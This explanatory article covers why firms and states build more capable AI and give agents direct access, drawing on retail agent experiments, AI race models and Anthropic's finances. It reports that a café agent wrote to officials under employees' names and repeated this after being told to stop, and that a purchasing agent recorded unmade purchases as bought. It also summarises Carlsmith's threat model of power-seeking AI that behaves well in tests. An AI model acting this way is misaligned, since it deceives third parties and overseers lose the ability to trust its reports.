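# Why firms, states and users push for more capable AI and give it direct access to the world

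## What the pressures are and who is under them

Companies, governments and private users are building more capable artificial intelligence (AI) and connecting it to payment accounts, software, machines and weapons, increasingly without a person approving each step. They do this under economic, political and cultural pressure. Better models earn more money, paying people to check what a model does is expensive, companies and states fear that a rival will get ahead, and people want to solve hard technical problems. These pressures can move even a cautious manager who would rather wait, because the business may not be able to afford the delay.

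Firms that use AI to order stock can let it place the orders or have it draft them for staff to review. *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that software from Atomic, a Boston startup, now automates 90% of purchasing for DashMart, a chain of hundreds of convenience stores run by the American delivery company DoorDash. The software places the daily orders, and employees handle the exceptions it flags. Atomic says in its marketing that routine orders go out under rules the customer sets and that a human planner decides the exceptions. GrubMarket, which makes software for food distributors, introduced a more cautious design in November 2026. Its agent reads supplier documents and drafts the purchase order, and staff can review each draft before they create an order (EconoTimes, *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*).

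The two designs differ more in what the software may do than in what it can work out. Capability is the range and difficulty of tasks a system can complete. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Atomic's software is a limited example of an agent because it follows its customers' rules. An actuator is anything through which a system changes the world, and in this trade the main one is a purchase order that a supplier will fill. An agent called Luna, at a shop in San Francisco, has more actuators. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave it a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras, blooloop reports. The card, phone and email account are actuators, and the cameras are sensors.

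Direct access means that a system can use its actuators without a person approving each action. GrubMarket's design allows for a person to approve every order, whereas DoorDash has people handle only the exceptions. A manager choosing between these designs weighs the wages and delay of human approval against the cost of a wrong order.

Some of that loss may fall on other people. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs bore the loss on the eggs, but the agent also sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its mistaken orders, and sent the police a permit application with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objected that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part, and argued that the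 operators should stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect others. Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The standard examples are more serious. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

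Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time spent on making a system less likely to cause harm. DoorDash's exception handlers are a small example. For AI developers, Askell and colleagues include data curation, testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical work. They also include the sales a company loses when it delays a product or decides not to build it. They think the company may never recover these costs through higher sales or avoided lawsuits.

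### Building a stronger system and giving it more access

Building a more capable system and giving a system more ways to act are two decisions, and either can happen without the other, though people often treat them as one.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes close to a case of an AI becoming more capable without gaining the most important kind of access, the ability to make payments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In its published instructions for the first phase, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit on goods from wholesalers, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and should not order much more than the machine and the storeroom could hold. The shop lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer, smarter models and added customer records,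 better stock data and a web browser. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Anthropic still deliberately withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a human before buying anything.

The case is imperfect evidence. The browser also widened the agent's access, as did a new tool for creating payment links, which let it collect money in advance. The better results came only partly from smarter models. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. People also still had to step in to prevent mistakes. The shop's agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

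The Stockholm café shows the reverse. Andon Labs trained no model for it. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) recounts how the company gave Google's Gemini a budget of a little over $21,000 and told it to run the café profitably. The agent arranged electricity and internet contracts, secured permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and on some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs attributed the ordering trouble to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, saying that the agent had no record of earlier orders once they dropped out of the window. About a month after opening, the café had sold roughly $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of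 the spending went on one-time set-up. Andon Labs calls the café a controlled experiment, so the losses are weak evidence of what a commercial owner would tolerate, but they do show that a company can give a model much more access than it can use competently.

Different people decide whether to build more capable AI and whether to give it direct access to the world, so a measure aimed at one decision can miss the other. A limit on training new models would not have affected the café, while a rule that a person must approve every purchase would have changed the café without restricting what Google could train.

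Still, the decisions affect each other. When a model handles money well, the lack of a payment interface looks like a waste. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, estimated that AI could replace a company's staff now in a vending machine business, in perhaps two years at something like Walmart and in perhaps five in health care. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the differences to regulation and physical unpredictability rather than intelligence. Petersson's company builds such agents, and the café's accounts give his guesses little support. The explanation of what holds back access is more persuasive than the dates.

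### Carlsmith's account of a deployment decision

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examined what goes into a decision to release a potentially dangerous system in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He defines deployment as the point when a system moves out of development and testing and into a position of real influence, even if people carry out its instructions. This definition is broader than direct access, so it includes GrubMarket's drafting agent. He also allows that deployment is often a series of small decisions, each granting the system a little more influence, rather than a single point. An approval step that shrinks from every order to one in ten fits this description.

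He writes about AI systems that can plan and are more capable than people at important tasks, and he thinks their usefulness is a strong reason to build them. He supposes that a laboratory, company or government has such a system and that it is in fact misaligned, meaning that in some circumstances it will seek power in ways its designers did not intend. The decision-makers can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. The question is why anyone would deploy it.

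Profit is an obvious motive, and a model's potential earnings are large enough to need separate treatment. Decision-makers may also seek power for themselves, their company or their country. A system may help to cure diseases or design cleaner technology, and it may bring its makers prestige. Scientific progress is also exciting and has its own momentum. Some people deploy a system because they believe they must keep up with a competitor, or because they want to prevent someone else from deploying a comparable one first. The importance of each motive varies a good deal with who is choosing. Prestige and scientific excitement presumably matter little in a grocery chain's purchasing department and much more in a research laboratory.

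Decision-makers may hold back from deploying a system because an unreliable product is likely to do poorly, because harm would have legal, regulatory and reputational consequences, or because they fear for themselves, their families and everyone else. These concerns influence them only to the extent that they believe the danger is real. That belief depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, how closely the tests resemble actual use, whether they have seen such failures before, and whether the system behaves deceptively when tested.

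Carlsmith draws all this as a diagram and calls it a toy model, since nobody need reason so explicitly. In symbols, the decision-makers deploy if

p × B + (1 − p) × (b − C)

is greater than the value of their best alternative. Here p is the probability they assign to the system being safe, B the benefit if it is, b the benefit they collect even if it is not, and C the harm they count as a cost to themselves. The small b matters. A misaligned system can make money for a while before anything goes wrong, and its owners may expect any trouble to be rare, minor or easy to contain.

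The formula also shows how an externality, harm to outsiders that the company leaves out of its calculation, can change the decision. In an invented example, p is 0.95, B is 10, b is 4, C is 50 and the alternative is worth nothing. The sum is 7.2, so the company deploys. If a failure would also do 250 worth of harm to outsiders, counting that harm lowers the sum to −5.3, and the company should hold back even though the system and the company's beliefs are the same.

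Carlsmith starts from a serious objection to the whole worry, which is that unsafe products usually fail to sell. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, people would not fly, so there would not be constant crashes. If nobody can give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, manufacturers will struggle to make money from the robots long before many of them are killing cats. Failure is also expensive for the seller. Carlsmith puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

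He accepts most of this, and argues that it makes the systems to worry about the ones that behave well enough to attract buyers. Buyers will reject an agent that visibly ignores instructions and choose one that performs well in every test. But good behaviour in tests can't show how an agent will behave in every situation it meets later, especially if it can recognise what its testers hope to see. He compares such agents to a laboratory population of engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and willing to design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment. Once a pandemic started, the pressure to use the chimpanzees would be very strong, and anyone who refused would fall behind those who used them.

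The retail experiments support parts of both positions. The café's napkin orders support the objection, since an owner who needed a profit would be unlikely to tolerate such ordering for long. DashMart adopted Atomic's software for a narrow, repetitive task, as the objection also predicts. But there is some support for Carlsmith on the gap between tests and use. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried an Andon Labs purchasing agent, it refused requests for firearms and detected a forged letter, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. Lichtenberg reports that it recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson himself said that it does very well with a single task.

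In Stockholm, the agent running the café wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Market discipline works through buyers, and the café's customers had no reason to notice this conduct because it didn't affect what they bought. Askell and colleagues argue that people who buy a complex AI system can no more inspect its safety than passengers can inspect aviation software, so they cannot pay less for the riskier one. These cases show that a system can be useful and still behave badly. None of them involves an agent seizing power, and they leave open how likely that is.

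### Who decides

The decision to build more capable AI and give it direct access to the world involves many people, few of whom see all of it. Carlsmith treats them as a single body for simplicity.

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, decide what to build, how long to test it and which tools to ship with it. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the strongest ones, and whoever downloads one alone decides what access to give it. Chip and cloud companies decide how much computing power to supply and to whom, and they earn more as models grow and agents run for longer.

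Business customers such as DoorDash decide which approval steps to keep. Petersson warns them that the danger to an established firm comes from new companies with almost no employees, which could undercut it on cost. His own shops don't yet show this, but an executive could start removing approval steps just because the threat seems plausible.

Individual users have so far been slower to give agents access to their accounts and payment cards. In August 2026 DoorDash told investors that orders placed by customers' AI agents had yet to make a noticeable difference, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). The user's consent is also not always enough. An agent can now fill a cart and pay for it, but the retailer decides whether to let it in, as PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) points out.

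Governments write the liability and safety rules that all these parties work under. They also buy AI, and they decide, through their armed forces, whether a weapon may fire without a person's approval.

Having many decision-makers is itself a risk, because they differ in caution and in what they stand to gain. If 100 of them each had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The real risks are not independent, since many decision-makers rely on the same few models, and Carlsmith notes that the safety of their systems may rise or fall together. But where safety depends on each decision-maker's restraint, he expects some not to show it, however careful the rest are.

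## Why developers racing for one prize choose speed over safety

A developer may know that its system is dangerous, expect to suffer in any disaster, and still cut its safety work, because careful work takes time and a less careful rival could finish first. Economists and philosophers have modeled such races mathematically, usually by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In an equilibrium, every developer may be acting sensibly given what the others do, even though all would prefer a slower and safer race.

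### A small lead leaves little room for safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a team can raise its score by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the first AI counts.

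A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI first and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can be high even between companies that don't hate each other, if the winner would take most of the market.

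Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The second team then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the second team. The two options are equally good when

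s − Δ = (1 − e)s

Solving for s gives s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Raising enmity to 1 lowers the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

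Teams can reach this result through a series of small cuts to safety. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both teams begin with complete safety. The leader would win and get a payoff of 1, and the second team would get 0.5. But the second team can cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. The two teams then take turns making small cuts, starting with the leader, until the leader's safety is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. The second team stops there because overtaking the leader would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

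The leader still wins, as it would have if no team had cut safety, but its expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and the second team's from 0.5 to 0.2. The leader can't fix this alone, because if it went back to complete safety, the second team would win with safety of 0.2 and the leader could expect only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so a reckless winner cannot escape the damage. They also assume that every team knows exactly how much risk each cut to safety adds. In practice developers disagree about the danger, and one that underestimates it would cut more than the formula implies. The model also leaves out customers who would refuse to buy an unreliable product, an objection that Carlsmith considered. The race ends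 when the first AI is built, so the model fits a single decisive breakthrough better than a market in which companies release a new AI system every few months.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk is always lower than when µ is small. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions at all. Armstrong and colleagues also compare three cases, in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, not even their own. They thought the last case was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

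Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The case without information shows most clearly why more teams add risk. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth es to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance that its AI causes a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en). Safety falls as more teams join because each team is less likely to win, so the expected loss from a cut shrinks while the gain stays the same.

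When the teams know everyone's capability, extra teams also make the race less safe because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1), and safety falls as this gap shrinks.

When teams know only their own capability, however, adding teams can slightly lower the chance of disaster, though only where the risk is already low. In this case the weak teams take the risks, since a strong team expects to win without taking risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

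In this model, more information usually makes the race more dangerous, because teams that learn they are close together cut back sharply on safety. But when enmity and µ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, since states that discover they are far apart compete less. Its model concerns military technology, but the reasoning applies to companies too. A published benchmark result could calm a race if it shows a wide gap, or intensify it if the gap is narrow.

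### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

Real developers decide how to divide computing power and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar choice. Its firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

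They find that when more firms share the same total resources, such as money and chips, the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Each firm has more rivals to beat, so it shifts resources from safety to speed.

They also identify a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school's news service, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

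This invented example is simpler than their model. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −30 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a firm that could stop the whole race by staying out should do so. But if a rival is going to build the system anyway, staying out is worth −0.3 × 30 = −9, while joining for an even chance of the prize is worth 3.5 − 9 = −5.5. The firm would therefore join, even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 35%, because joining would still be worth about −7.3.

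In this example, neither firm would start racing unless it expected the other to race. This is a reason to take developers' beliefs about their rivals seriously, even when those beliefs are wrong.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. In a market with few firms, extra resources may also make AGI safer, because developers have enough to spend on both speed and safety. Once the market exceeds the critical size, extra resources make AGI less safe.

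Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think their model helps explain why some heads of AI companies publicly warn of the danger and call for regulation while investing billions in development. The explanation is coherent, since a limit on all companies would relieve the pressure on each. But an executive might also behave this way because they think their own company is the safest one to win, or because they hope regulation will keep out new competitors, and the model provides no way to distinguish these motives.

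### How much of the speed comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to measure how much each pressure contributes. Gan follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

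Gan compares this race with a common rule that limits every competitor and sets the research share at the level best for the three companies together. That level may not be best for everyone else, because Gan leaves out what customers gain and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
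|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge grows over time, so developers know more about how to control each level of capability when they reach it. Gan asks how much danger must fall before a developer will accept one more month of delay. He measures danger as the total hazard over the whole period, and a 1% fall means that this total drops by 0.01.

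Under the common rule, the companies weigh only the cost of waiting for their money, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. They accept another month of delay whenever it cuts the total hazard by at least that much.

A racing developer has more reason to hurry. If it waits a month and its rivals do not, total hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three waited. The developer also loses ground in the contest for a commercial prize, and Gan values that loss at 2.5% a month, on top of the 0.25% for waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a third of the fall in hazard is worth at least 2.75%, so the full fall must be at least 8.25%, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

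Gan splits the 8.25% into the three parts. Discounting, the preference for earlier money, accounts for 0.25%. The externality of shared hazard adds 0.50%, because a catastrophe at one company would destroy the value of all three, but each company counts only its own loss. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5%.

The contest is responsible for less than these figures suggest, because the two larger forces, the contest and the hazard developers ignore, strengthen each other. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard, so every private reason for speed, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to the hazard. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard its own research adds, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of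 the difference. The average, 65%, is a fairer summary than either figure alone.

A more basic weakness is that the calculation rests on assumptions. The 18 months for a racing industry is an input, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an input. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to match that share. The resulting strength is moderate, giving a developer a year ahead of two level rivals a 55% chance of the prize, against 33% if all three were level. Nobody has measured it, though, and the contest's estimated effect is large partly because the model attributes to it whatever the other two forces don't explain.

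The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause. Below about 12%, the method stops working, because discounting and shared hazard alone would push the developers past the assumed half. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%. He argues, reasonably, that the chance should be higher in a fast takeoff than in those general estimates, but a reader who accepts the survey figures cannot use his breakdown.

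There is also some reason to doubt the 69-month figure. The common rule cuts capability research to less than a thousandth of computing power, nearly halting it, and the takeoff ends only because the supply of chips keeps doubling every six months. The companies in the model accept this because they lose no customer revenue by waiting. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe. Gan's argument that developers will move faster separately than they would together is much stronger than his estimate of the difference in speed.

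### When rivals can watch and respond

In all these models, each firm chooses once and keeps to its choice. Real companies watch each other and can change their plans, so they can reward each other's restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when such rewards are enough to slow a race without government intervention.

In one model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what this knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk does not fall as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

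Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race side by side, and safety knowledge advances at 60% of their top speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety knowledge, their profits grow by 6% a year, 4 percentage points less. If racing carries a constant hazard above 4% a year, both firms are better off slowing down together.

A shared interest in pacing does not guarantee it, because either firm could still break away. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to their current positions. They find that racing is the only such equilibrium when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Expecting that a rival would respond to a lead by giving chase, leaving both firms racing, can give a firm a reason to hold back now.

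This weakens the simplest argument for racing, that a developer that slows down only hands the prize to someone else. But two firms that both think the danger is small will still race, and if they are wrong, they may find out too late to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also study only two firms, with no newcomer who could take advantage of a pause.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its newest systems until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In a continuing race, information helps because each firm can match its rival's restraint and knows that the other will notice if it cheats. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually adds danger, but they modelled a single decision, in which a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting safety further.

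It is uncertain how much rivals would slow down if one developer did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's baseline, even when one developer almost stops its research, rivals only reduce the share of computing power they use for research from half to about a third.

### Races in the laboratory

The theories assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired strangers online and gave each an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

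Unsafe work also paid more in each round. If both players worked safely, each earned 1 unit, and if both worked unsafely, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

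The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had worked unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

From the second round on, people chose unsafe work 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe work less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as the original model implied.

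The rules may partly explain this. In a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win. Even in the 90% version, that round creates only a 10% risk of losing everything, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of the 59 that two consistently safe players would each receive. A high maximum risk therefore gives players little reason to be safe in every round, though it is a good reason not to be unsafe all the time.

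The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice much better than the size of the risk did. The odds that a player would choose unsafe work were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe work if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. The pattern mostly disappeared after a player's own unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these relationships only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the associations don't prove one player's move caused the other's.

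In August 2026 a team that included both researchers had seven language models, most of them small, cheap versions, play the same game, each against a copy of itself (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

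The averages don't show how differently the models played. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. This makes sense for two identical players. In a nine-round race at the lowest risk, two players that are always unsafe can expect about 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 for two that are always safe. At the highest risk, they can expect only about 7. People's play varied far more. Their races fell into all eleven patterns that Pham and colleagues identified, while nearly all the races by the two Claude models fell into two.

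These percentages are not a reliable ranking of the models' safety, because telling a model that its company's executive was cautious or bold changed its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but a model's choices are weak evidence of its strategy unless someone has checked that it understands the position.

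Neither experiment can show how often an AI company will cut safety work. People played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, with no colleagues, customers, regulators or engineers to object. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiments did not test the danger in the theories, which is a disaster that would hurt everyone. Every player also had a rival throughout, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without competition.

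The game with human players offers some evidence about how people respond to a competitor. Many seem to have responded in kind to the other player's last move. An executive with the same habit would treat a rival's shortcut as a reason to take one, but might also match a rival's restraint if it were visible.

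## What a more capable model earns its developer

A more capable model attracts customers, whose spending raises the developer's revenue and its value to investors. The developer spends much of that revenue on the next model. It can also raise more capital and buy more computing power, which it uses both to serve customers and to train a stronger model. Theoretical models of AI races usually treat the reward for building a better AI as a single prize, which leaves out this reinvestment.

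Anthropic's accounts show this loop in unusual detail because the company had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added results for July to September a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### How sales pay for the next model

Anthropic's revenue grew very fast in the spring of 2026 and more slowly in the summer. These figures come from the filings, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*:

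| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

A year earlier, Anthropic had earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Much of the growth came from existing customers, who together were spending about nine times as much as a year before (a net revenue retention of about 900%). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900.

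Despite these sales, Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of that loss. Anthropic had raised money through notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and it recorded the increase as a loss although no cash left the company. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

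This growth attracted investors. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It was then ahead of OpenAI in both value and reported revenue (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The sale and a private placement together raised $119.5 billion before fees, with about $1.9 billion going to existing shareholders and the rest to the company, according to Anthropic (2026).

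Of this money, $26 billion came from companies that sell Anthropic chips or cloud services, or that make parts for them: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These companies can gain from Anthropic's orders as well as from a rise in its shares. Such suppliers already earn a great deal from AI. On November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

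OpenAI's accounts are less certain, because the company has not published them in a prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that $34 billion to Microsoft. Investors still valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion. Investors' money can therefore keep the loop going for years before sales cover the costs.

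Anthropic's sales have begun to cover its computing costs. In late 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. Its computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion. If all of that was computing, about $6.5 billion was left for research and training. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is more than the whole bill and may include other research costs. On either figure, Anthropic spent far more on computing to develop models than to run them for customers.

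About 80% of its revenue in that half-year came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. An agent that works through the night runs up a much larger bill than a single question does. Usage pricing therefore gives a developer a reason to build long-running agents and to discourage needless approval steps, since the developer earns nothing while an agent waits for a person.

### Paying for computing power years ahead

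A developer can lose sales because it has too little computing power. An analyst told Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that if Anthropic runs short, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarce capacity at a higher price. It did the last of these in the third quarter, spending $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This spending was the main reason it went from a profit to a loss.

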